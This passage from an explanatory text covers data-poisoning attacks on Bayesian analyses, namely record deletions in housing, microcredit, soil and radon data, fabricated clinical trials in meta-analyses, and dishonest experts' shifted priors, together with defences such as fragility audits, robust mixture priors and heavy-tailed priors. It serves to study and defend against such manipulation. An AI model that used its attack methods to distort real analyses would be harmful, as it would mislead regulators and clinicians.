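Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday (2026) let the attacker alter the values in the records instead. According to Naveiro and colleagues, that analysis covers likelihoods from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution, paired with *conjugate* priors. A conjugate prior gives a posterior of the same form, which the analyst can calculate from a formula. In the calibration log, subtracting 0.56 from every entry would lower the gain to 0.944, just as the deletion and the copy did. The log would still have five different entries, but all of them would be false.

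### House prices and microcredit

Carreau and colleagues tested their attack on a standard Boston housing dataset with 404 entries, each listing 13 characteristics. The attacker wanted to hide the effect of the number of rooms on price. Thirty changes, or about 7% of the data, cut the estimated effect from 3.2 to 0.8 and left the estimate for house age largely unchanged. The attacker mostly deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few.

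They also varied the priors, since the attacker might guess the analyst's prior wrongly. One was a *horseshoe* prior, which pulls weak effects towards zero. Another was vague, and a third was narrow and centred on an effect of 3. The table gives the estimated effect of rooms after 30 changes.

| Prior the attacker assumed | Analyst uses horseshoe prior | Analyst uses vague prior | Analyst uses narrow prior |
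|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.21 | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| Horseshoe | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.59 |
| Vague | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| Narrow | 0.43 | 0.46 | 1.38 |

A wrong guess hardly weakened the attack. The narrow prior protected the analyst somewhat, but only because it was centred close to the correct answer. A dishonest expert could have centred it elsewhere.

A larger example used records on 16,560 businesses from a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico. Without tampering, the estimated effect of credit on profit was −4.71, with a posterior standard deviation of 6.02, so the trial gave no good evidence that credit helped. A total of 20 deletions and copies, equal to 0.12% of the data, raised the estimate to 6.28, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who looked only at whether the interval included zero would have concluded that microcredit raised profits.

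This small number of changes was enough because the model assumed a normal distribution, while a handful of businesses had extreme profits. The attack reduced the posterior standard deviation from 6.02 to 3.22. In this model the standard deviation is proportional to the estimated noise, so the noise variance must have fallen by about 70%. At most 20 of the 16,560 records had accounted for most of the unexplained variation in profit. The attack's success was therefore due as much to a badly chosen likelihood as to the attacker's skill.

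The trial also shows how a complete target can hinder an attacker. One business that received credit was such an outlier that deleting it alone would have shifted the estimated effect considerably. When allowed one deletion and given a modest target, the attack did not delete this business, because doing so would also have moved the noise estimate away from the target. The attack deleted it only when Carreau and colleagues set a far more extreme target for the effect.

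### Twenty soil samples

Naveiro and colleagues used moment matching on a survey of 152 soil samples from beside the river Meuse, which records concentrations of zinc and other heavy metals. They imagined a regulator who wants to know whether land that floods every year or two has more zinc than land that floods less often. The regulator's model allows for distance from the river, elevation, organic matter and smooth variation across the area. On the full data, frequent flooding raises the logarithm of zinc concentration by 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. The regulator might cite this result to restrict building on the floodplain, so a developer would have a reason to make it disappear.

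The attacker could only delete samples and aimed for an average effect of zero. In one of the most successful runs, deleting 20 samples reduced the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The interval's width grew only from 0.48 to 0.51, so the regulator would see a precise-looking estimate of almost no effect.

The deletions would have been hard to guess. They were scattered along the river and included both kinds of land. Naveiro and colleagues compared them with a simpler attack, which scores each sample by how strongly its zinc level supports a flooding effect and deletes the 20 with the highest scores. After the simpler attack, the posterior median was 0.27 and the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.48, still entirely above zero. The two attacks had only eight deletions in common. The best samples to delete depended on the other characteristics of each site and on its neighbours.

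The search method mattered more here than in the simulation. On average over five runs, the fractional searches came close to zero with 20 deletions, while the step-by-step search needed 30. The one-shot search did not reach zero even with 40.

### Seven homes in other counties

The other real data set that Naveiro and colleagues attacked was a survey of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The survey covers 919 homes in Minnesota's 85 counties. A regulator has to decide whether to order work on a new home in Lake County before anyone has measured its radon level. The work costs 2,000. Doing nothing has a health cost of 700 per unit of radon (a picocurie per litre of air), up to 50,000. The regulator should therefore order the work if the expected health cost is above 2,000.

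The prediction comes from a *hierarchical model*, in which the counties share information:

log radon = county level + floor effect + noise

county level = overall level + uranium effect × uranium in the soil + the county's own deviation

The floor effect accounts for whether the radon measurement came from the basement or the first floor. The survey has fewer than 11 homes per county on average, so estimates for one county also use data from the others. This normally improves the estimates, but it also lets a record from one county affect a decision in another.

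On the full data, the expected health cost for a new basement in Lake County is 2,188, so the regulator should order the work. The attacker may delete homes anywhere except Lake County. Deleting seven homes, or 0.76% of the survey, lowers the expected cost to 1,976, so the regulator should do nothing. With six deletions, the two options are tied.

The seven homes were in five counties: two each in Carver and Marshall, and one each in Cottonwood, McLeod and St. Louis. Deleting them lowered the model's estimates of Lake County's radon level and of the noise, and both changes affected the prediction for the county. To separate the two effects, Naveiro and colleagues used a simplified calculation that replaces each parameter with its posterior average. It puts the expected cost at 2,165 before the attack and 1,947 after. The lower radon estimate accounted for 173 of the reduction, and the lower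 noise estimate for another 46. Noise matters because the model predicts the logarithm of radon. On the original scale, high readings lie much further above the typical value than low ones lie below it, so less noise means a lower average.

The two Carver homes had low radon levels, and the expected cost for Carver rose after the attack. Removing them could still have helped the attacker in Lake County through the shared uranium effect or the noise estimate. Someone checking the data for missing high readings might not have suspected these two deletions.

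### Corrupt sample or corrupt model?

The soil attack contaminates only the sample. The regulator wants to estimate the effect of flooding in the surveyed area from the 152 samples. The attacker removes some of them and leaves the prior and the likelihood untouched. The housing and microcredit attacks also contaminate only the sample. Huber's contamination model doesn't cover these three attacks because it allows only added observations, but they still belong with attacks on the sample.

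In the radon case, the unknown quantity is the level in a home that nobody has measured, so there is no sample from that home to corrupt. Everything the regulator believes about it comes from a model fitted to historical records of other homes, so the attack is causative. If someone later took an accurate reading in the home, the regulator would combine it with a corrupted prior for homes in Lake County and might still underestimate the danger.

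The soil attack would also become causative if the regulator used the estimated flooding effect to predict zinc levels on unsampled land. The attacker would delete the same records, but the survey would now supply the model for a new problem. The sensor's calibration log can likewise serve both as data to be analysed and as the source of a model for another problem.

*Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack on the observed data rather than the assumed model. The decision-maker has a joint normal distribution for several related quantities, observes some of them, and infers the rest. The attacker alters the observed values while keeping them plausible. In the radon example, the attacker would falsify a measurement from the new home and leave the survey alone.

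### What the attacker needs

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on published or simulated data. They assumed that the attacker knows every record, the prior and the likelihood. In the radon case, the attacker also knows the regulator's utility function, including the 700 and the 2,000. Naveiro and colleagues chose these assumptions to measure how vulnerable an analysis is to a well-informed attacker.

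Some of this knowledge would be easy to get, since public bodies often publish their data and methods, and the housing results suggest that an attacker doesn't need the exact prior. The power to delete records is harder to get, but people who prepare data for analysis already have it. The version of the radon survey used in this experiment leaves out homes with incomplete records, so an insider could have had seven homes removed by blanking one field for each instead of deleting the records.

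Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its expected cost was only 188 above the cost of the work, so a few deletions might reverse the decision. The seven deletions reduced the expected cost by 212. A county with an expected cost of 3,000 would need a reduction nearly five times as large. In the soil survey, 20 samples are 13% of the data, so their loss would be hard to miss.

In simulations with 100 records and a budget of 10 changes, Carreau and colleagues found that the attack had little effect when noise was very low and became much stronger as noise increased. When the records agree closely, deleting or copying some of them can't change the answer much.

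Saving 2,000 on one house would hardly justify the effort or the risk. A developer planning many houses in Lake County would gain more, because the same seven deletions lower the expected cost for every new basement there.

### Detecting a deletion

An analyst can search for copied records, and exact duplicates of a precise measurement are suspicious. But as Carreau and colleagues point out, many real data sets contain genuine duplicates, so discarding every duplicate loses valid data. An attacker can also switch to only deleting records, which they call "far harder to detect". They did not test this, but there is good reason to believe it when the analyst has only the data.

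After a deletion, every remaining record is genuine, so the analyst has no added outliers to remove. The noise also fell after the attack, sharply in the microcredit trial and slightly in the radon survey, so a check for poor fit would have been less likely to raise concern. Robust estimators can't restore missing records, but they may reduce what the attacker can gain because they limit the influence of extreme records.

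Outside information can make detection trivial. If the survey office reports collecting 919 usable records and the file contains 912, something has gone wrong, and a second copy of the file would show which homes are missing. Serial numbers would also reveal gaps, unless the attacker could renumber the file. These checks work only if someone counted or copied the records before the attacker reached them. They would not help if the attacker had persuaded seven households to stay out of the survey.

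### Auditing for fragile conclusions

An analyst can also estimate beforehand how much damage a few deletions could do. Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed an audit that looks for the smallest share of the data whose removal would overturn a conclusion. It calculates an influence score for each record, then adds up the scores from the largest down until the predicted change is big enough to overturn the conclusion. The analyst can then remove those records and refit the model to see whether the conclusion actually changes. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) extended the audit to Bayesian analyses that rely on random draws from the posterior.

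The audit's calculation is nearly identical to the attacker's. Naveiro and colleagues show that the one-shot search gives the same ranking as the audit when the attacker can only delete records and targets a single average. A regulator could therefore run the attack first and learn that the Lake County decision depends on seven homes in other counties. It would make sense to verify those seven records and keep a protected copy, or simply to measure the radon in the new home once it is built.

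An audit based on a single ranking can miss a vulnerability. In the soil survey, the one-shot search could not bring the flooding effect to zero with 40 deletions, but searches that recalculated the rankings nearly did so with 20. A regulator relying on the one-shot result would have overestimated the strength of the evidence. Recalculating the rankings as the weights change gives a more reliable answer but takes much longer.

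A fragile conclusion is not evidence of tampering, since the microcredit result depended on a few extreme businesses even in the original data. An audit after an attack may still give a useful warning. The poisoned radon estimate is only 24 below the cost of the work, so an audit would probably flag the decision to do nothing as fragile too. An attacker with a larger budget could push the estimate further below the cost and make the false conclusion look secure.

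### Defences built for a different attack

Most published Bayesian defences deal with *evasion*, an exploratory attack that alters the input for a new prediction. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops attacks that change the characteristics of a new case, within a set limit, to move either a particular prediction or the whole distribution of predictions. In the radon example, a developer might claim that the lowest living space is on the first floor when it is in the basement. The survey and the fitted model would still be correct.

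Bayesian defences against evasion include a model of the attacker, so that the prediction accounts for how someone might have altered the input. Naveiro and colleagues suggest extending this approach to poisoning, using their own attacks to model what an opponent would do. Deletion makes this harder than falsification does, because it leaves no altered record to work back from. The analyst has to consider how many records might be missing and what they might have contained.

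## Fabricated clinical trials in pooled medical evidence

Researchers staged the attacks on the housing, soil and radon data, but in medicine, false records have entered analyses that doctors used to treat patients. One clinical trial rarely settles a question, so researchers pool the results of many, and the analysis of a new trial may also include results from earlier ones. Invented patients can distort both kinds of analysis.

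### How a meta-analysis pools trials

A *systematic review* gathers the trials that bear on a question, and a *meta-analysis* combines their results into a single estimate. When the outcome is death, each trial usually supplies a *risk ratio*, which is the share of patients who died on the treatment divided by the share who died on the alternative. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The analyst takes the logarithm of each ratio, yᵢ, and its standard error sᵢ, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved it. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

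pooled estimate = Σ weightᵢ × yᵢ ÷ Σ weightᵢ, where weightᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

Large trials dominate the result because they have small standard errors. This method assumes that the treatment has the same effect in every trial. A *random-effects* model lets the true effect vary between trials with standard deviation τ, and the weight of trial i becomes 1/(sᵢ² + τ²).

The choice of model affects how much harm a small false trial can do. Suppose a large trial has a standard error of 0.05 and a small one 0.25. The small trial gets 4% of the weight under a fixed-effect model, but 29% under a random-effects model with τ = 0.2. In *Cochrane*, an article about the systematic-review organisation of that name, Roberts and Ker (2016) warn that random-effects models worsen the bias from small trials for this reason. A small false trial that contradicts the others can also raise the estimate of τ, and so increase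 its own weight. Whoever invents a trial also invents the number of patients, which largely determines the standard error.

### Seven trials of hydroxyethyl starch

Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that doctors infuse into a vein to restore a patient's blood volume. The German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt was one of its best-known advocates. According to *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns*, a German state medical association told journals in February 2011 that 88 of Boldt's articles lacked ethical approval, and the editors of 18 journals announced that they would retract them. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* reports that investigators also found that several of the papers were fabricated. By then, Boldt's data had entered systematic reviews and clinical guidelines around the world.

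Zarychanski and colleagues reviewed 38 trials comparing starch with other fluids in critically ill patients in *JAMA* in 2013. Seven of the trials were Boldt's, and they calculated the risk of death with and without them. The table combines the figures in HealthDay's *IV hydroxyethyl starch not OK in critically ill patients* and MDedge's *Hydroxyethyl starch riskier in acute fluid resuscitation*.

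| | With Boldt's trials | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that reported deaths | 35 | 28 |
| Patients | 10,880 | 10,290 |
| Risk ratio for death (95% interval) | 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) | 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) |
| Extra deaths per 100 patients (95% interval) | 1.20 (−0.26 to 2.66) | 1.51 (0.02 to 3.00) |

Boldt's trials supplied 590 patients, or 5% of the total. The rounded figures imply that patients in those trials died less often on starch, with a combined risk ratio of very roughly 0.8 if the trials' weight matched their share of patients. Including them was enough to lower the bottom of the interval to 1.00. The result is so close to the threshold for statistical significance that MDedge called it a significant increase in deaths, while Adamik and Yozova (2019), in *Starch Wars*, describe it as no association.

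The mortality estimate itself hardly changed. With Boldt's trials excluded, starch also raised the risk of kidney failure by 27% and the use of dialysis and similar treatment by 32%, and both confidence intervals were well above no effect. CRD's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*, an independent appraisal, judged the review's conclusion reliable.

Boldt's trials probably had more influence before 2012. Two large trials that year enrolled 7,000 and 798 patients, and the dates and patients suggest that Zarychanski's pool included both. Without them, Boldt's trials would have supplied about 19% of its patients instead of 5%. Adamik and Yozova think the fraudulent data may have hidden the harm for many years. In 2013, the European Medicines Agency advised doctors not to give starch to critically ill patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a boxed warning to the label.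 Both agencies relied particularly on large recent trials by other investigators, which had exposed the harm and diluted the suspect data.

Nobody had shown that these seven trials were false. They remained in the literature because the misconduct investigation did not cover papers published before 1999, and Zarychanski and colleagues set them aside because of Boldt's later record. Later retractions made this look prudent. In 2015, Retraction Watch's *Three more retractions for former record-holder Boldt, maybe more to come* reported that new retraction notices pointed to data manipulation, and that one of the retracted papers dated from 1991. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* puts Boldt's total retractions at 240.

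Other reviews have changed more substantially. Roberts and Ker describe a Cochrane review that found that high doses of the drug mannitol reduced deaths after head injury. The review had to be rewritten when an investigation could not confirm that three of the trials had taken place. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several reviews concluded that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin saved lives. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* reports that these reviews included trials that appear to have been partly or wholly fabricated, including one whose spreadsheet contained repeating blocks of data. Without those trials, the evidence no longer showed a clear benefit.

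### Fraud with no attacker in mind

People who invent trials may want only a publication or a promotion, and may never have thought about meta-analysis. Their motive does not affect the pooled estimate, which depends only on the reported effects and standard errors. A defence that works against every possible set of false records, such as Barni and Tondi's test, therefore also covers honest mistakes and fraud that was not aimed at the pooled estimate.

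Motive affects which false records are likely. Someone trying to overturn a particular conclusion would bias every fake trial in the same direction, while the biases from fabricators with unrelated aims might partly cancel out. But a fabricator who wants to get past reviewers has good reason to invent ordinary-looking results, and so may produce much the same records as an attacker trying to avoid detection.

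### How common false trials are

Published averages rarely reveal fabrication, so the best evidence comes from journals that have asked for individual patients' records. Carlisle, an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked every randomised trial submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020 for copied rows, impossible values and wrong calculations (*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, 2020). Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if it had so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it after publication.

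| Trials submitted | Number | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual records | 153 | 44% | 26% |
| Without individual records | 373 | 2% | 1% |
| All | 526 | 14% | 8% |

The 153 trials were not a random sample. At first, Carlisle requested records only for trials that looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal requested them for all trials from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The early requests had little effect on the overall rates. They produced only 16 of the 153 spreadsheets, and Carlisle's counts imply almost the same rates, 43% and 26%, for the other 137. The choice of countries may have mattered more, since Carlisle found false data in 2 of 11 inspected trials from Japan and 9 of 10 from Egypt. Carlisle wondered whether personal bias had contributed to such differences.

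Carlisle also says that the zombie category is one person's opinion, and it covers incompetence as well as lying. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* therefore overstates the finding when it describes 26% of the trials as "entirely fabricated". The 2% figure for trials without individual records is almost certainly too low, because Carlisle sometimes found false data only on a second or third look at a spreadsheet, and most trials without these records had little data to check.

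Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of these submissions from the period after the change of policy. They classed 35 (17%) as problematic enough to warrant retraction, and individual records were available for all 35. All came from single hospitals or centres, but Bramley and colleagues found no reliable way to distinguish them from other trials by their published features. The usual risk-of-bias assessment did not help either, rating 34% of these trials as high risk, compared with 44% of trials with less serious problems.

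These trials were submissions to *Anaesthesia*, which rejected many of them, although rejected trials can appear elsewhere. Newer estimates concern trials already in use. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes an assessment of 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews, of which 95 (25%) merited exclusion. Removing them made an important difference to the conclusions or their implications in six reviews. A guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of eligible trials. Both figures count trials that failed a trustworthiness screen, which is a looser standard than proof of false data, and neither can be generalized to medicine as a whole.

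*Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes an auditing project whose first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity. The trials involved had been cited in 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews. A review can cite a trial without pooling its data, so these citation counts are a better measure of the trials' reach than of the harm they did.

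### Checking trials before pooling them

Reviewers now have tools for screening trials before they pool them. Kirkham's *INSPECT-SR Guidance* sets out the checks for one such tool, INSPECT-SR, as four groups of questions. These cover retractions and other notices, the conduct and registration of the study, its text and figures, and its results. A reviewer asks, for example, whether the researchers could plausibly have recruited so many patients, or whether a table also appears in another paper. The reviewer also asks whether other studies by the same team give cause for concern. Such concern is essentially why Zarychanski and colleagues excluded Boldt's trials.

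Reviewers can use the tool without proof of deliberate wrongdoing, as Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* explains. They can therefore act before an investigation ends, which matters because investigations can take years or never start. But they will also sometimes exclude genuine trials. Carreau and colleagues' experiments showed how much an attacker can achieve by deleting sound records, and a dishonest reviewer could use vague doubts about trustworthiness as a pretext for excluding sound trials. Setting the criteria before looking at the trials' results makes this harder.

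Most of the checks also rely on what a trial's investigators chose to publish. Carlisle had earlier developed a test of whether patients' characteristics at the start of a trial, such as age and weight, were too similar or too different between groups for random assignment to explain. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that a strict version flagged only about 1.6% of unretracted trials in a set of 5,087. At *Anaesthesia*, 61 of the 73 trials with false data showed nothing unusual on this kind of test. The same article warns that invented patient records can be statistically plausible and contain no obvious anomaly.

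### Borrowing old results as a prior

Fabricated trials in a meta-analysis corrupt the sampled data, as the deletions from the soil survey did. The attack becomes causative when researchers use those earlier results to set the prior for a new trial, because the prior is part of the assumed model.

Researchers like to borrow data from earlier trials because a new trial then needs fewer patients. Schmidli and Weber (2018) give the example of secukinumab, a drug being tested for a form of spinal arthritis. A traditional design would have given the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to another 24. But eight similar trials of other drugs had already included placebo groups, so the new trial could borrow their placebo data and give fewer patients a placebo.

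To turn the eight results into a prior, the analyst assumes that the response rates in all the trials, including the new one, come from a common distribution:

θ*, θ₁, …, θ₈ ~ normal(μ, τ²)

Here θ* is the log-odds of a placebo response in the new trial, and the other θs are the log-odds in the old trials. The same kind of hierarchical model linked the Minnesota counties. The old data give estimates of μ and τ, which lead to a prediction for θ*, called the *meta-analytic-predictive prior*. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools*, by Weber, Li and colleagues, presents software that does this calculation.

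If the old trials disagree, τ is large and the prior is wide, so the new trial borrows little from them. One false result that stands out among seven genuine ones therefore does limited harm. Several false results that agree are more dangerous, because they can make τ small and the prior narrow.

### A prior that can abandon its history

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, proposed a safeguard. The analyst mixes the historical prior with a vague one that covers a wide range of values:

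robust prior = w × historical prior + (1 − w) × vague prior

The weight w is the analyst's probability, before the trial, that the history applies. Let H be the probability density that the historical prior gave to the new data, and V the density that the vague prior gave to them. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the history after the trial is

w × H ÷ (w × H + (1 − w) × V)

If the new data are far from what the history predicted, H is tiny and the analysis falls back on the vague prior.

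Suppose patients on a placebo improve by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 between patients. The new trial has 25 placebo patients, whose average improvement is exactly 20 points, with a standard error of 4. The historical prior has a standard deviation of 2, so it carries as much information as 100 patients, and the analyst gives it a weight of 80%. The vague prior has the same centre and a standard deviation of 20. Someone who wants a drug to look good has fabricated the historical data so that the placebo seems less effective than it is.

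| Average improvement in the history | Weight on the history after the trial | Final estimate (truth: 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (honest) | 95% | 20.0 |
| 14 | 89% | 15.7 |
| 11 | 73% | 14.7 |
| 8 | 37% | 16.1 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 19.2 |

The safeguard almost completely removes the influence of the crudest fabrication. But when the fabricated history gives an average of 14, the weight on the historical prior rises from 80% to 89%, even though 14 is wrong by 6 points. The historical prior predicted a new average within about 4.5 points of 14, so a result of 20 is only mildly surprising. The vague prior is spread so widely that it gives 20 about half the density that the historical prior does. If the drug does nothing and its patients also improve by 20 points, the analysis will credit it with a benefit of 4.3 points. Without the vague component, the estimated control average would have been 15.2,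 only half a point lower.

The most damaging lie in this example is about 9 points from the truth, because larger lies have less influence and smaller ones introduce less error. Novartis' *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach* describes conflict between a prior and new data as a matter of degree that an analyst cannot clearly diagnose, so moderate lies can go undetected.

Making the vague prior vaguer would make the problem worse. With a standard deviation of 200 instead of 20, it would give less density to any particular result, so a history of 8 would keep 83% of the weight instead of 37%. A larger placebo group would help. With 100 new patients and a history of 14, the estimate would be 17.7, but borrowing was meant to avoid recruiting those patients.

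An older method, the *power prior*, discounts the history by a fixed amount regardless of the new data. Counting each historical patient as a quarter of a new one would give the history the weight of 25 patients, the same as the new placebo group. A false history of 14 would then give an estimate of 17, better than the robust prior's 15.7, but a false history of 0 would give 10, worse than the robust prior's 19.2. The better choice depends on whether the analyst is more worried about crude errors or subtle ones. Neither method can distinguish a false history from a true one with the same results.

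### What the FDA expects of historical priors

In January 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on trials whose main conclusions rest on Bayesian methods. Its recommendations are not binding. According to Ji's *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the central message is that sponsors, the companies running the trials, must justify their designs, particularly when they borrow outside information.

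The guidance cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the agency approved in 2022. The main analysis of its final trial formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product. A prior based on a sponsor's own earlier trial relies on data from a party with an interest in the result. The guidance addresses one form of this problem by asking sponsors to set rules for choosing sources before searching for them, consider evidence against the drug, and show that they did not pick favourable studies. It also asks that the data be reliable enough for the decision, and says that trials designed to support regulatory decisions will usually qualify.

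The agency describes both power priors and mixture priors without prescribing one method of discounting, and observes that methods which respond to the new data offer protection when the history conflicts with that data. Sponsors should report how many patients the prior is worth, repeat the analysis under other priors, and simulate the trial under a range of plausible conflicts, including one in which the drug has no effect. A sponsor who ran these simulations for the placebo example would learn before enrolling anyone that a false history could cause the 4.3-point error, but not whether this history was false.

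The FDA recommendation most relevant to fabrication is that borrowed information should typically come from patient-level data. The agency's stated reason is that such data let reviewers judge how relevant the old trial is and adjust for differences between its patients and the new ones. Patient-level data would also let reviewers make the checks that exposed most of the false trials at *Anaesthesia*. Those checks take skill and time. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours analysing one spreadsheet with 536 rows, in which the copied blocks became visible only after sorting by age, height and weight.

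## Dishonest experts who supply forecasts, priors and labels

A regulator can ask to see the patient records used to build a prior from old trials, but an expert's opinion may rest on nothing that anyone can inspect. The analyst can then only compare the opinion with the new data, the expert's answers to other questions, or the views of other experts. A dishonest expert can exploit each of these comparisons, whether supplying a prior, a series of forecasts, or labels that teach a system what people prefer.

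### A shifted prior

Suppose the pressure sensor's gain is 1, as the analyst assumes, and ten readings average exactly 10, the true pressure. The noise in each reading has a variance of 1, so the average has a variance of 1/10. The inverse of a variance is called the *precision*, so the data have a precision of 10. An honest engineer expects a pressure of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a precision of 4. The posterior mean weights each source by its precision:

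estimate = (10 × sample mean + 4 × prior mean) / 14

The estimate is 10, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.27.

A dishonest engineer instead puts the prior mean at 13. This raises the estimate by 4 × 3/14 = 0.86, or more than three posterior standard deviations. But the lie is easy to catch with a test from *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006), in which the analyst checks how surprising the sample mean would be if the prior were right. Under the prior, the sample mean has a mean of 13 and a variance of 1/4 + 1/10 = 0.35, or a standard deviation of 0.59. The observed 10 is five standard deviations away, which would happen by chance less than once in a million samples.

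The engineer can pass the check with a smaller lie. At the 5% level, the check allows a distance of 1.96 standard deviations, so the engineer can shift the prior by 1.16. That still moves the estimate by 0.33, or 1.2 posterior standard deviations.

It would also leave the analyst worse off than having no expert. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give a formula for the break-even point. If the prior has standard deviation τ and its centre is wrong by δ, then with n readings whose noise has standard deviation σ, it improves the estimate on average only if

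n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

In the example, the prior helps as long as δ, the distance between its centre and the truth, is below about 0.77. An honest prior centred on the truth cuts the expected squared error from 0.10 to 0.05, while one centred 1.16 away from the truth raises it to 0.16.

The engineer can do more damage by also exaggerating how certain the prior is. With a precision of 40 instead of 4, the largest shift that passes the check falls to 0.69, but the prior now has four times the weight of the data, so the estimate moves by 0.55. The 95% interval runs from 10.28 to 10.83 and excludes the true pressure. However, no prior that passes the check can move the estimate more than 1.96 standard errors (0.62 here) from the sample mean, whatever its centre and precision.

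If the analyst had a hundred readings that averaged 10, the original shift of 1.16 would fail the check. Even if the analyst ignored the failure, the shift would move the estimate by only 0.04. Evans and Moshonov stress that enough data can overcome a bad prior but not a bad likelihood. But analysts turn to experts mainly when data are scarce.

### What to do about a conflict

A failed check does not prove dishonesty. Honest experts whose priors are accurate would fail a 5% check one time in twenty, and others will be mistaken. Evans and Moshonov think adjusting a prior just to remove the conflict is hard to justify. They suggest collecting more data or switching to a noninformative prior, which could not conflict with any data. They also suggest comparing the conclusions under both priors and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. That comparison is worth making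 even when the prior passes. In the pressure example, it would show the analyst that the engineer's opinion accounts for all of the 0.33.

*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes setting up a hierarchy of priors before seeing the data. If the initial prior conflicts with the data, the analyst moves up the hierarchy until the conflict disappears. This leaves the analyst less room to choose a replacement prior that gives a convenient answer.

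All these remedies assume that the data deserve more trust than the expert. Evans and Moshonov tell analysts to check the likelihood first, but the likelihood from the carefully doctored calibration log would pass. If the log held a hundred readings centred on 8 instead of 10, an honest engineer's prior, centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 1, would narrowly fail the 5% check. An analyst who then switched to a noninformative prior would discard the only honest source.

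### Priors with heavy tails

An analyst can also choose a prior whose influence fades by itself as the conflict grows. A normal prior does the opposite. Its pull on the estimate is proportional to its distance from the data, so a big enough lie can move the estimate any distance. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, recommend alternatives such as the *Cauchy* distribution. It is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails fall much more slowly:

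density ∝ 1 / (scale² + distance from centre²)

If the dishonest engineer supplies a normal prior centred on 13, it makes a pressure of 10 about 66 million times less plausible than 13. A Cauchy prior with the same centre and a scale of 0.5 makes it only 37 times less plausible, and ten readings easily outweigh that difference.

| Shift in the prior | Chance of data at least this surprising under the normal prior | Error with normal prior | Error with Cauchy prior |
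|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1.16 | 5% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 3 | under 0.0001% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 10 | practically zero | 2.86 | 0.02 |

With the Cauchy prior, no shift can move the estimate by more than about 0.17. A moderate lie does the most harm, as with the robust mixture prior for clinical trials. If the engineer is honest, the posterior standard deviation is 0.26, about the same as with the normal prior, so the protection does not make the estimate noticeably less precise here.

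Fúquene and colleagues applied the idea to a trial of a rotavirus vaccine in Venezuela, using a prior from an earlier trial in Finland. Nobody had lied, but the vaccine worked much better in Finland, where children's exposure to the virus was different. The Venezuelan data alone showed a 52% reduction in the odds of gastroenteritis. A normal prior raised the estimate to 63%, and a Cauchy prior only to 53%.

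A referee objected that researchers who have built a prior carefully will want it to influence the result, or at least want someone to investigate why it conflicts with the data. Fúquene and colleagues reply that people may know roughly where a quantity lies but can hardly say how fast their belief falls off far from the centre, so the analyst may as well choose tails that make the result robust. The analyst can also report results under several priors, they add. The referee's objection still holds where dishonesty is possible, because nobody has a reason to question the expert if the prior loses its influence unnoticed. Running the conflict check as well would solve this.

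Heavy tails also require the analyst to decide in advance which source should give way. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, describe how to place them so that conflicts resolve in favour of the more credible source. If the data are normal and the prior is heavy-tailed, the posterior follows the data when they conflict, even if the data come from a sensor with a doctored gain. The theory is also incomplete. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs for models with one or many parameters, but say that the results do not begin to cover models as complex as those in routine use.

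### Language models as experts

Researchers have begun asking language models for priors. The analyst describes the problem, and the model returns a mean and a standard deviation for each unknown. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested how well models estimate population statistics and found that larger models were more accurate, but extra reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. Letting models search the web made the accurate ones less accurate and improved others slightly.

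Zou and Liu studied priors for regression, where the unknowns are the effects of several features on an outcome such as a house price. They compared priors from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with standard priors centred on zero. On 18 outside data sets, with only 20 records each, the language model's prior clearly helped on six and did substantial harm on four.

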